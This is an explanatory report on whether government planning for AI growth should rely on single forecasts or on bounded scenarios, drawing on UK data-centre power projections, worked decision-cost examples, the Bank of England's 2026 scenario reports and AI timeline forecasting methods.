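# Single forecasts and bounded scenarios of AI capability growth in government planning

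## What forecasts and scenarios are, and what governments use them for

Governments make decisions that depend on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, and they usually have to commit before anyone knows. They can base a decision on a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, and they can test a plan against scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of what could happen. The choice matters most when the commitment is large and slow to carry out. For example, a ministry that wants data centres powered and running in 2030 has to approve sites and grid connections now, while experts still disagree about what AI systems will be able to do by then and how many people will use them.

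*Climate change versus economic growth, a dilemma?* (Black, 2026) reproduces a Guardian report that two British government departments were planning for 2030 with very different numbers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which wants Britain to lead in AI, forecast a need for at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which is responsible for the carbon budget, had no separate projection for data centres. It pointed to its figures for commercial services, which appeared to show the entire sector adding 528 megawatts (about 0.5 GW) between 2025 and 2030.

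The 6 GW figure is for capacity, the most that sites can draw, whereas DESNZ was projecting growth in actual use. Some of the 6 GW may also exist already, since Computer Weekly's *Data dive* put total UK data-centre capacity at around 1.6 GW. Even if all of that existing capacity counts towards the 6 GW and the remaining 4.4 GW runs at half load, demand would grow by 2.2 GW, roughly four times what DESNZ allowed for the whole sector. The Guardian could not establish how the discrepancy arose.

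The other available figures don't settle who is right either. Computer Weekly judged from the planning status of known projects that the country was on course for 4.9 GW by 2030. The energy regulator Ofgem projects 20 GW of future data-centre demand, based on asking customers what grid connections they will want, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint*. The IET's *AI data centre boom could push up UK electricity demand* reports that the total capacity of contracted connection offers, for projects of every kind, rose from about 41 GW in November 2024 to around 125 GW by June 2025, and attributes much of the growth to proposed AI data centres. For comparison, peak demand in Great Britain on 11 February 2026 was 45 GW. Developers will presumably never build much of what they have asked to connect.

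### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A point forecast is one number or date that a forecaster offers as the expected or most likely outcome. DSIT's figure of at least 6 GW of AI-capable capacity in the UK in 2030 is close to a point forecast, although "at least" makes it a floor, and Computer Weekly treats it as a target. The difference matters because, if capacity reached only 4.9 GW in 2030, a single published figure wouldn't show whether the forecasters had overestimated the need or the government had failed to meet it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has a similar headline figure for the United States, estimating that data centres could use roughly 11.8 per cent of the country's power by the end of the decade (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

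Governments like point forecasts because other calculations need an input. Emissions estimates, grid plans and budgets all depend on a demand figure, and any errors in it carry into them. DSIT had estimated that AI compute would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, but later replaced this with 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years. Computer Weekly reads the first figure as annual, which makes the correction about a hundredfold. The mistake was in the arithmetic, so a different forecasting method would not have prevented it.

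A probabilistic forecast is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, or a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In an invented example, a forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance that UK capacity in 2030 will be less than 3 GW, an 80 per cent chance that it will be 3 to 9 GW and a 10 per cent chance that it will be more than 9 GW. Grid connections for 9 GW would then have a 10 per cent chance of being too small, and a planner can weigh that chance against the cost of building more.

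A scenario carries no such probability. In one scenario, AI progress might slow after 2027, firms find fewer uses for the systems than they had hoped, developers abandon half their sites, and capacity stops at 3 GW. The parts have to be consistent with each other. A scenario that combined booming use with 3 GW of capacity would need to include a reason, such as data centres abroad serving British customers. The research group Convergence Analysis describes a scenario more formally as a combination of parameters, each set to a particular value, often with a narrative attached.

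Bounded scenarios are a small set of these accounts that spans stated lower and upper limits for a given date. For example, one account might end at 3 GW in 2030, another at 6 GW and a third at 12 GW. Each limit, or bound, is the lowest or highest outcome judged plausible, and events can still go past it. The range "3 to 12 GW" doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is to fall inside it, or where, so it isn't a probabilistic forecast. Official documents often supply only part of the set. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex*, for example, uses projections by the consultancy McKinsey in which the load from AI computing equipment grows from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW by 2035 under high demand. Because this is an upper figure and is for 2035, it can't be compared directly with the 6 GW for 2030.

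The usual reason for a government to give up probabilities, useful as they are, is deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put on its key variables, or how to value the possible results. The British dispute involves all three to some degree. DESNZ projects from a sector of the economy and Ofgem from what customers say they will want, so a probability distribution for 2030 would depend heavily on which model the forecaster chose. Campaigners and ministers also disagree about how much carbon a data centre can justify emitting.

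The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios to which the office attached no likelihoods, defines deep uncertainty more strictly than RAND does. Under its definition, even the range of possibilities is unknown, and more data cannot resolve the uncertainty. This seems too strict for data-centre capacity, because planning consents and construction starts narrow the estimate for 2030 as the date approaches, and nobody could defend a bound without knowing something about the range. RAND's definition requires only ignorance or disagreement about the model and the odds, so it fits the planner's position better.

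Scenario planning began in military analysis. strategy+business traces it to Herman Kahn, who as a young analyst at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s told brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. It reached the oil company Royal Dutch Shell partly through a 1967 exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), an archival history, reports that the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took part. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack complained that most scenarios merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and do not help anyone decide.

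His complaint also applies to "3, 6 or 12 GW". A minister who sees only the three numbers will probably pick the middle one and use it as a point forecast. To use the numbers better, the minister has to know what would lead to 12 GW and what the early signs would be.

### Capability, adoption and demand for compute

A figure for data-centre power depends on three quantities that planners often conflate. Capability is what AI systems can do. Adoption is how widely people and organisations use them. Demand for compute is the processing power needed to train and run them; the UK government's *UK compute roadmap* describes compute as processing power that chips deliver and data centres house. Planners can infer less about the other two quantities from a forecast of any one than they might expect.

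*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, makes a related distinction. It separates when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in common products and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The length of these gaps is uncertain. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. The report adds that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment, so the historical gaps are a weak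 guide. The Government Office for Science also separates job losses from adoption, because a technology can spread widely without replacing the people who use it.

A hypothetical example shows that capability and power demand are only loosely connected. Suppose 30 million people each give an AI system 20 tasks a day, and each task uses 10 watt-hours. They would use 6 gigawatt-hours a day, an average draw of 0.25 GW. If adoption doubles, the draw doubles to 0.5 GW. If adoption stays the same but the systems become good enough to do longer tasks that use ten times the energy, the draw rises to 2.5 GW. Better chips or more efficient software could then halve that. Technical progress can therefore raise or lower demand, and a planner who knows only that "AI will be much more capable by 2030" can't tell which it will do.

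Demand also depends on what the computers are doing. Training is the computation that builds a model, and inference is the computation that runs it for users. The annex projects that inference will overtake training as the main source of UK demand, with generative AI inference making up as much as 62 per cent of the total by 2035 in some scenarios. It attributes the shift to adoption in retail, banking and public services. If this is right, a mediocre model that every bank uses would put more load on the British grid than a brilliant one that stays in a laboratory. Some of that load may fall outside Britain, since a British bank may run its model in another country. However, the annex expects services that need very fast responses to become more important, and these benefit from a nearby data centre.

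The measure of AI capability that planners meet most often is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50 per cent. The evaluation organisation METR gives systems tasks whose human completion times it has measured or estimated, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. According to the Government Office for Science's account of METR's work, that length was about 12 hours for the leading models by February 2026. The system itself may work for a much shorter or longer time than the human would. It also fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is shorter. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, and the office cautions that the result does not imply the same autonomy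 in other kinds of work. A 12-hour horizon is therefore poor evidence that a system could handle a day and a half of a social worker's cases, and it provides no evidence about how many councils will buy the system or how much electricity it will use.

### Compute policy and deployment policy

Government decisions about AI fall roughly into two groups, compute policy and deployment policy. Compute policy covers power supply, data centres, public supercomputers and legal thresholds on training compute. Deployment policy covers the rules for releasing a model, the use of AI in public services, and labour measures such as retraining. Compute policy depends mostly on demand for compute, while deployment policy depends mostly on capability and adoption, so a projection that is useful to one ministry may be nearly useless to another.

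Their lead times differ too. The compute roadmap dates from July 2025. It includes a £750 million national supercomputer in Edinburgh that should go live by 2027 and at least one "AI Growth Zone", an area for large data centres, of more than 1 GW by 2030, according to BABL AI's *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership*. If everything goes to plan, the supercomputer will take around two years and the large site around five. New power stations and transmission lines usually take longer. Computer Weekly could estimate 2030 capacity from planning records because much of what will exist by then must already be in them.

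Reversing a project of this kind is cheap at the start but becomes expensive as work proceeds. In 2025 the industry association techUK complained of a year of inconsistent compute policy, in which the government had halted an exascale machine in Edinburgh (one able to perform a billion billion operations a second). The roadmap then placed a national supercomputer in the same city. Stopping before construction saves most of the money but loses time, and techUK noted that many of the country's existing systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The owner of a completed data centre can rent it out for other work, but a transmission line to an unwanted site has fewer alternative uses.

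Compute policy also includes legal thresholds, which impose duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. A legislature can write or amend a threshold much faster than a utility can build a power station. Sarma and colleagues see why thresholds are appealing, since officials may find inputs easier to observe than abilities, but they call the measure crude. The same amount of compute can produce models of different capability, developers can design their training to stay under the threshold, and outsiders struggle to verify the figures. They would keep thresholds as a supplementary rule of thumb.

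Deployment policy mostly changes faster than power planning. A department can suspend a chatbot in a benefits office within days and rewrite its guidance within months, although a new statute may take a year or more. The department can therefore wait for evidence that would arrive too late for a power planner. Sarma and colleagues would base workforce measures on observed changes in the labour market, but they would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people are using it.

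A rule that is easy to reverse can still have effects that are hard to reverse. If a regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it, a later ban will not retrieve the copies already downloaded. A benefits office that has replaced its caseworkers with software can switch the software off in an afternoon, but it will need months to recruit and train new caseworkers.

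## Deciding whether one forecast is enough

A government can ask its advisers a question about 2030 in four ways. Suppose an energy ministry wants to know how much power AI data centres will need that year. It could ask for one number, such as 6 GW. It could ask for a probability distribution, such as a 30 per cent chance of 4 GW, a 50 per cent chance of 6 GW and a 20 per cent chance of 12 GW. Or it could commission three scenarios that end at 4, 6 and 12 GW, with or without probabilities.

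The single number is the easiest to use but omits the most information. The distribution also shows how far demand might be from 6 GW, and that it could exceed that figure by more than it could fall short. Scenarios without probabilities give the ministry the same three outcomes along with their causes, but it can't calculate an average cost from them. Scenarios with probabilities seem to offer all of this, but the probabilities help only if the advisers have some basis for them.

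### When the spread changes the decision

In this example, the ministry has to choose a capacity now and can't change it before 2030. Each idle gigawatt costs 1 unit, and so does each missing gigawatt. If the ministry builds 6 GW, there is a 0.3 chance that 2 GW will stand idle and a 0.2 chance that 6 GW will be missing. The expected cost, the average over the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. The expected cost is 2.6 for building 4 GW and 5.4 for building 12 GW. Building for the most likely outcome is therefore the best plan, and the ministry would have lost nothing by hearing only "6 GW".

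Now suppose a missing gigawatt costs 5, perhaps because AI companies that can't get power move abroad and stay there. An idle gigawatt still costs 1.

| Capacity built | Cost if demand is 4 GW | Cost if demand is 6 GW | Cost if demand is 12 GW | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 0 | 10 | 40 | 13.0 |
| 6 GW | 2 | 0 | 30 | 6.6 |
| 12 GW | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |

Building 12 GW is now cheapest on average, even though the ministry believes there is an 80 per cent chance that at least half of it will stand idle. The forecast has not changed, so a ministry that knew only the most likely figure would have built 6 GW without realising that its expected cost was higher.

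The general rule comes from asking whether to add one more gigawatt to a plan. Let c_idle be the cost of an idle gigawatt, c_short the cost of a missing one, and F the probability that demand will be no higher than the capacity already planned. The extra gigawatt will stand idle with probability F and will fill a gap with probability 1 − F. It is worth adding if

c_short × (1 − F) > c_idle × F,

which rearranges to

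F < c_short / (c_short + c_idle).

The ministry should therefore keep adding capacity until the chance of having enough reaches c_short / (c_short + c_idle). Statisticians call this capacity a quantile of the distribution. In the example, 4 GW has a 0.3 chance of being enough, 6 GW has a 0.8 chance and 12 GW is certain to be enough. When the two costs are equal, the ratio is 0.5, so the ministry should build 6 GW. When a missing gigawatt costs five times as much as an idle one, the ratio is 5/6, or about 0.83. This is just above the 0.8 chance that 6 GW provides, so the ministry should build 12 GW. The plan changes from 6 GW to 12 GW once a missing gigawatt costs more than four times as much as an idle one.

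Even when the costs are equal, the ministry has to ask for the median specifically, because an adviser's "central estimate" could mean the median, the mean or the most likely value. The rule picks the median, the value that demand is as likely to exceed as to fall below. In the example, the median is also the most likely value, but the mean is 6.6 GW, and building 6.6 GW would have an expected cost of 2.16 instead of 1.8. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the most likely outcome would be 4 GW, but the best plan would still be 6 GW.

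One forecast is also enough if the plan is cheap to change. A department that can cancel a chatbot contract at a month's notice can plan on the most likely level of use and correct its mistake later. Power plans are harder to change, but a ministry can sometimes buy flexibility. Suppose it builds 6 GW and pays for land and grid rights that would let it add another 6 GW in time if demand were heading for 12. Apart from the price of the rights, its expected loss would be 0.6, from the 2 GW that stand idle if demand is low. The best fixed plan has an expected loss of 5.4, so the ministry would come out ahead if the rights cost less than 4.8. However, it would have no reason to buy them if it had only a single forecast of 6 GW.

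A single figure can also hide a judgement about how to weigh possible harms. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions because they weigh those harms differently. For example, two departments could use the same distribution. One responsible for the carbon budget might consider an idle gigawatt as bad as a missing one and want 6 GW, while one that wants to attract AI companies might use the five-to-one ratio and want 12 GW. If an official then publishes "the country needs 12 GW", outsiders cannot tell whether she expects high demand or is insuring against it. DSIT's stated need for "at least 6 GW" is ambiguous in the same way.

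One forecast is enough when errors in either direction would do about the same harm, or when the plan is already easy to change. In other cases, the planner also needs to know the range of possible outcomes. But a probability distribution shows that range at least as well as scenarios do, so the weakness of point forecasts doesn't by itself justify using scenarios.

### The case for scenarios

In a report drafted largely by language models, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treat the forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around". They base this on a comparison with defence, where planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, or for another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing on its probability. The event need only be plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation. They add that planning for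 inconvenient scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

The comparison works well for contingency plans but less well for construction. A ministry can write a plan for each of ten emergencies because the plans cost little more than staff time, but it can't build 4 GW, 6 GW and 12 GW at once. When preparation is expensive, it has to choose which scenarios to fund, and requiring them to be "plausible and consequential" won't rule out many. Sarma and colleagues warn that an argument from the great harm of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of precaution, while the harms of excessive precaution, such as rules that favour large incumbents or research that never happens, are diffuse and easy to overlook. Likewise, under the quantile rule, if a missing gigawatt costs 99 times as much as an idle one, the ministry should build for any outcome that has more than a 1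 per cent chance, so it needs to know whether the chance is 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has given governments similar advice about economic policy. News Ghana reports that Bo Li, its deputy managing director, told a meeting in Washington on 15 April 2026 that governments should not lock policy into one view of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread. He described two scenarios that the IMF had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others. Adoption is gradual and uneven in the first, and faster and more widespread in the second, where the economy has to make large adjustments early on. Li said that the consequences for labour markets, interest rates and public finances could differ greatly between the two, and he favoured policies with high option value, which keep choices open. Land and grid rights for an extra 6 GW are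 an example.

Li still took likelihoods into account. He distinguished a most likely baseline from less probable but more damaging outcomes, which amounts to a rough probability distribution in words, and he wanted governments to attend to both. His advice rules out planning on the baseline alone, but it leaves open whether the alternatives should be given numerical probabilities.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top. They argue that planning cannot follow the most likely forecast and must account for the range of possibilities and show it. Their main example is pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a different virus, which people without symptoms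 could pass on, and the preparations had not allowed for that.

This example supports scenarios better than the general point about spread does. A wide probability distribution for influenza deaths would not have helped planners anticipate transmission without symptoms, because they had missed a feature of the disease rather than misjudged a number. Data-centre planning has the same problem. Demand of 12 GW could come from a few enormous training sites near power stations, or from hundreds of smaller sites that serve users in cities. A distribution for total demand does not distinguish between these cases, but the grid operator would have to build different lines for each.

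*Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009) argues in general terms that probabilistic methods work for uncertainties planners understand well enough to list the possibilities and estimate their odds, but not for a discontinuity that changes the structure of the problem. On this view, the largest benefit of scenarios is that decision-makers notice vulnerabilities they would otherwise have missed. That benefit is hard to measure because it doesn't depend on any of the scenarios coming true.

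Mengesha and colleagues also offer a way to decide without probabilities. They collect scenarios for four kinds of AI crisis, including loss of control over an AI system and AI-assisted biological attacks. The scenarios differ on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended. For each scenario, they rate possible government actions on criteria that include whether the action would help, whether it would harm third parties and whether anything else could replace it. A government can then rank the actions by the share of scenarios in which they pass its chosen test. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every test. If this result held up, a government could start on those two actions before settling on probabilities or an attitude to risk.

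The pilot is too small to establish that. It covered 13 of 65 possible government actions, the research team rated them itself, and no action received more than two ratings. One test, which counted only actions that would stop the crisis, also produced a very different ranking.

Counting the share of scenarios in which an action works also has a drawback. It gives every scenario the same weight, so a type of future counts for more if the set includes more scenarios of that type. A planner who declines to state probabilities can therefore end up using implicit ones, which may be ones that nobody would defend. Mengesha and colleagues mention an American case in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. They concede that their own scenarios fit a future of very rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

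### The case for a forecast

The greatest advantage of a forecast is that it can be proved wrong. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests the bank's past economic forecasts for accuracy, bias in one direction and efficiency, which broadly means whether the forecasters made full use of what they knew. These tests can also show where an error came from. Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, reports in his speech *Central reservations* that much of the bank's largest inflation error, in late 2022, came from energy prices and other global developments that the forecasters had not foreseen. He also identifies a run of errors in one direction between February 2025 and February 2026, and traces part of it to the bank's practice of taking its assumptions about future interest rates from financial markets.

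Nobody can check three scenarios without probabilities against the outcome in the same way. If demand reaches 12 GW, the 4 GW scenario wasn't wrong, because it wasn't a prediction. A critic can object only if the outcome falls outside the range of all three scenarios.

Scoring forecasters on past predictions is of limited use for AI. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can have a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because it hasn't arrived. Forecasters who do well on precise, short-term questions may do badly on vague, long-term ones. Existing scores on AI questions are also unimpressive. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different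 set of AI questions, was more favourable but also found AI questions harder than most. Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207 on those with a yes-or-no answer. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

A poor score is still useful to a ministry because it shows how much to trust the forecasts. Forecasts of power demand are also easier to score than forecasts of AGI, because demand can be measured every year. A ministry that wants a figure for 2030 can ask the same forecasters for figures for 2027 and 2028, then check their accuracy before committing all the money.

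Budgets and grid plans also need a single figure, which scenarios can inform but can't replace. Someone will eventually turn scenarios of 4, 6 and 12 GW into one number, and a published forecast at least makes that choice public.

A single figure can also help separate organisations coordinate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry adopted it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms planned research and investment around the same expected date for each improvement, which helped make the forecast come true. A power forecast could work similarly if developers, turbine makers and the grid operator all prepared for 6 GW. But they would also share any error in the forecast. If a country built 6 GW, demand might match the forecast only because nobody could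 connect any more, so the forecast would look accurate even though it had limited demand.

Government departments need a common baseline for the same reason. The dispute between DSIT and DESNZ resulted from not having one. The Government Office for Science hopes that its scenarios will serve as a shared baseline for thinking about AI across government. They could give departments the same vocabulary and set of possible futures, but not necessarily the same numbers. One department could plan for "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and few organisations adopt it, while another plans for "Transformation Economy", in which AI displaces workers on a large scale, and both could cite the same document.

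The most serious objection to scenarios without probabilities is that readers supply their own. In two of the office's five scenarios, AI progress has slowed by 2030. In another two it has continued at its current rate, and in one it has accelerated sharply. A hurried official might take this to mean odds of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Another might assume that the scenario closest to current trends is the real forecast. The office endorses neither reading, but it has not offered an alternative.

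### The Bank of England without a central forecast

The Bank of England has recently tried several of these forms on real decisions. For many years its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the interest rate known as Bank Rate, published the path it considered most likely for inflation, with a fan chart whose widening bands showed the probabilities around that path. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the bank's forecasting. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, he found that the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention, and he told the bank to eliminate them. He also advised it to publish alternative scenarios regularly and to put less emphasis on its central forecast, though not to drop it.

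The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reported that the bank would reconsider the role of the central projection but thought the use of scenarios needed "careful consideration". By February 2026 the bank had settled on using both, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had a central projection, which most of the committee regarded as a reasonable baseline, and several scenarios that departed from it.

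Then conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. The April edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) replaced the central projection with three scenarios. In Scenario A, energy prices followed the path implied by futures markets and had no lasting effect on wages and other prices. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed higher for longer and the knock-on effects were modest. Inflation rose to a little over 3.5 per cent at the end of 2026 in both scenarios. In Scenario C, energy prices rose much further, the knock-on effects were strong and inflation peaked at over 6 per cent. The report did not say how likely each scenario was.

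The minutes in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) record that members of the Monetary Policy Committee disagreed about how likely each scenario was. Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on scenario B and some on C. Dave Ramsden put equal weight on A and B. Alan Taylor favoured a zone between A and the path that the bank's usual assumptions would have produced. Catherine Mann expected stronger knock-on effects than the scenarios included. Outsiders know about these differences only because the committee publishes a paragraph from each member, whereas nobody publishes the odds that officials in different departments have in mind when they read a set of AI scenarios.

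Yet eight of the nine members voted to leave Bank Rate at 3.75 per cent. This is some evidence that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on probabilities. It is weaker evidence for AI infrastructure, because the committee could wait. It meets regularly and could raise the rate later if Scenario C began to look likely, and several members said they wanted more information first. A ministry that has to approve a grid connection five years before anyone uses it would find it harder to wait.

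Taylor used his speech that June to defend the central forecast. He argued that scenarios cannot provide a baseline probability distribution or anchor what households and firms expect, and that if the bank doesn't state a central view, markets and commentators will supply one. He also thinks a central forecast still exists when the bank stops publishing it, because every scenario departs from some central case, which its authors have to know. Removing the fan chart doesn't remove the uncertainty either, since, as he put it, "the fan is still there". He would keep scenarios as a complement to the forecast and give the public some guidance on their probabilities. He repeated a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, that when people see an odd number of scenarios, they tend to assume the middle one is the central case.

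How far this applies to AI depends on whether there is a central case to depart from. The bank has economic models that produce one. The Government Office for Science instead combined possible values of six uncertain factors, including AI capability, adoption and international cooperation, so its scenarios are mostly not adjustments to a baseline. The exception is capability, which the scenarios describe as having slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends. The trend therefore acts as a baseline, even though the office doesn't call it a forecast. Taylor's argument holds for capability, which planners can measure, but is much weaker for the rest of the scenarios.

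By July the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) had a central projection again, and the committee judged that inflation was more likely to be above it than below it. The November edition of the *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) used a central projection as a "reasonable baseline", with one scenario for higher inflation and another for weaker demand. Huw Pill, the bank's chief economist, says in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* that reform of this kind has "no clear stopping rule", so the arrangement may change again.

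The bank's November projection also gave an early indication of how the April scenarios had done. The bank now expected inflation to reach around 5 per cent by the middle of 2027, which is in the wide gap between the peaks of Scenarios B and C. In his June speech, Taylor had calculated that the central forecast the bank would have published in April under its usual assumptions lay between A and B. A committee relying on that forecast would have expected less inflation than the bank now did, whereas the three scenarios together covered the new figure. However, the 5 per cent is itself a projection, and one episode can't show which method is better in general. The scenarios also gave no indication that inflation might peak between B and C.

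### Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Like the Government Office for Science, some electricity planners do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on scenario analysis in energy, quotes the British network company National Grid as saying that it does not do so for any of its scenarios. The paper gives several reasons why assigning probabilities is difficult, and they also apply to AI.

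One problem is that the probability of a scenario is often undefined. A forecaster can't say how likely a "high" electricity price is until someone decides where "high" begins. The same is true of "12 GW in 2030". The chance that demand will be exactly 12 GW is practically zero, so the 0.2 in the ministry's example has to stand for a range, such as everything above 9 GW. If the ministry moved the boundary to 8 GW, the probability would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. The authors can solve this fairly easily by publishing the boundaries along with the probabilities.

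Scenarios with many parts are harder to deal with. Suppose a scenario requires rapid progress in AI, wide adoption, cheap electricity and no new trade restrictions on chips, and each of these has a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, and every added detail lowers it further. If rapid progress made wide adoption almost certain, the figure would be noticeably higher, so forecasters would have to estimate every such link. A sensible compromise is to attach probabilities to ranges of the outcome that the planner cares about, and to use the detailed story only to illustrate how demand could end up in one of those ranges.

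A further difficulty is that a government's own decisions can change the odds. Approving grid connections for 12 GW, for example, makes demand more likely to reach 12 GW. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general, saying that officials who know an event has a 20 per cent chance still know little about whether a particular policy would change the odds. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the odds under one policy and then under another. The Government Office for Science avoids the problem by assuming no UK government intervention in any of its scenarios. Forecasters could likewise state their probabilities on the assumption that policy stays as it is.

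A more basic objection is that some quantities have no probabilities worth stating. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021), a paper on long-term energy scenarios, distinguishes what is uncertain from what is unknowable. Decades of weather records make it reasonable to give a probability distribution for the output of wind farms, but a distribution for the future cost of building wind farms is much harder to justify. The paper argues that adding probabilities where data are missing makes a model more complicated and harder to refute without making it more accurate.

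Some of the factors that determine AI power demand have good records, and others don't. Data centre operators have records of how much electricity a given chip uses and how heavily they load it, so engineers could put a defensible range on both for the next few years. Planners have no comparable records for estimating how many firms will hand entire jobs to AI systems in 2030. A planner could therefore write separate scenarios for adoption and give a probability range for power demand within each one, without claiming to know how likely each scenario is. For example, if adoption is slow, demand might have a 90 per cent chance of being between 3 and 5 GW.

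Using several scenarios postpones the question of likelihood but may not remove it. Convergence Analysis, which favours scenario planning, concedes that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners will then have to decide which group is more likely. Planners could instead use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as limiting worst-case regret. But such a rule gives a far-fetched scenario the same weight as a likely one, so someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

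Planners can make this easier by working backwards from the decision. In the ministry's example, where a missing gigawatt costs five times as much as an idle one, building 12 GW is better than building 6 only if the chance of the 12 GW outcome is above one in six, or about 17 per cent. The advisers only need to say whether they think the chance is above or below that threshold, and don't have to agree on a distribution. Their disagreement doesn't affect the plan if all their estimates fall on the same side. The ministry should build 6 GW if the estimates run from 3 to 10 per cent, and 12 GW if they run from 25 to 50 per cent.

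When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the disagreement matters, but a small error in the probabilities causes only a small loss on average, because the two plans have similar expected costs near the threshold. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for 4 GW, 0.55 for 6 GW and 0.15 for 12 GW, and the ministry wrongly believes the original figures and builds 12 GW. Its expected cost is 5.7, compared with 5.1 for building 6 GW. However, the 12 GW plan never costs more than 8, while the 6 GW plan costs 30 if demand is high. A minister who could not survive a loss of 30 might reasonably choose the larger plan even if its expected cost were somewhat higher.

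## Gathering projections that disagree and explaining why

The ministry's advisers only had to judge whether the chance of needing 12 GW was above or below one in six. To do that, they needed some view of what AI will be able to do by 2030, and the published projections seem to contradict each other. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave mid-2028 as his median date for AI that could take over a leading company's programming. Two months later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at 2050. Part of this 22-year gap is real disagreement, but part arises because the two dates are for different milestones. A planner has to separate the two parts before using either date.

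### How forecasters arrive at their dates

The most direct method is to measure AI systems repeatedly, fit a line to the results and extend it. METR (2026) does this with its time horizon and finds that the horizon doubles every 88.6 to 196.5 days, depending on which models the trend includes. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on this scale in late 2025. In September 2026, Epoch put the trend at 14 points a year, so the pace had held roughly steady.

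Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes past trends will continue, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also doesn't show what a score means in practice, since nobody knows how many index points separate current systems from one that could run a benefits office.

Compute-based models start from how much computation advanced AI might require. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biological comparisons, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and projected when somebody could afford that much. Her median date was about 2052. Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published critique of AI forecasts, notes that her comparisons span seventeen orders of magnitude, so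 the answer depends heavily on how she weighted them. Two years later she changed the weights, the hardware estimates and the target, and her median moved to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses that put newer trend data into models of this kind and get about 2030. They also describe a model by Tom Davidson that simulates how AI speeds up AI research, and its output depends mostly on a few very uncertain assumptions about automation. Nobody has systematically replicated either Cotra's or Davidson's model.

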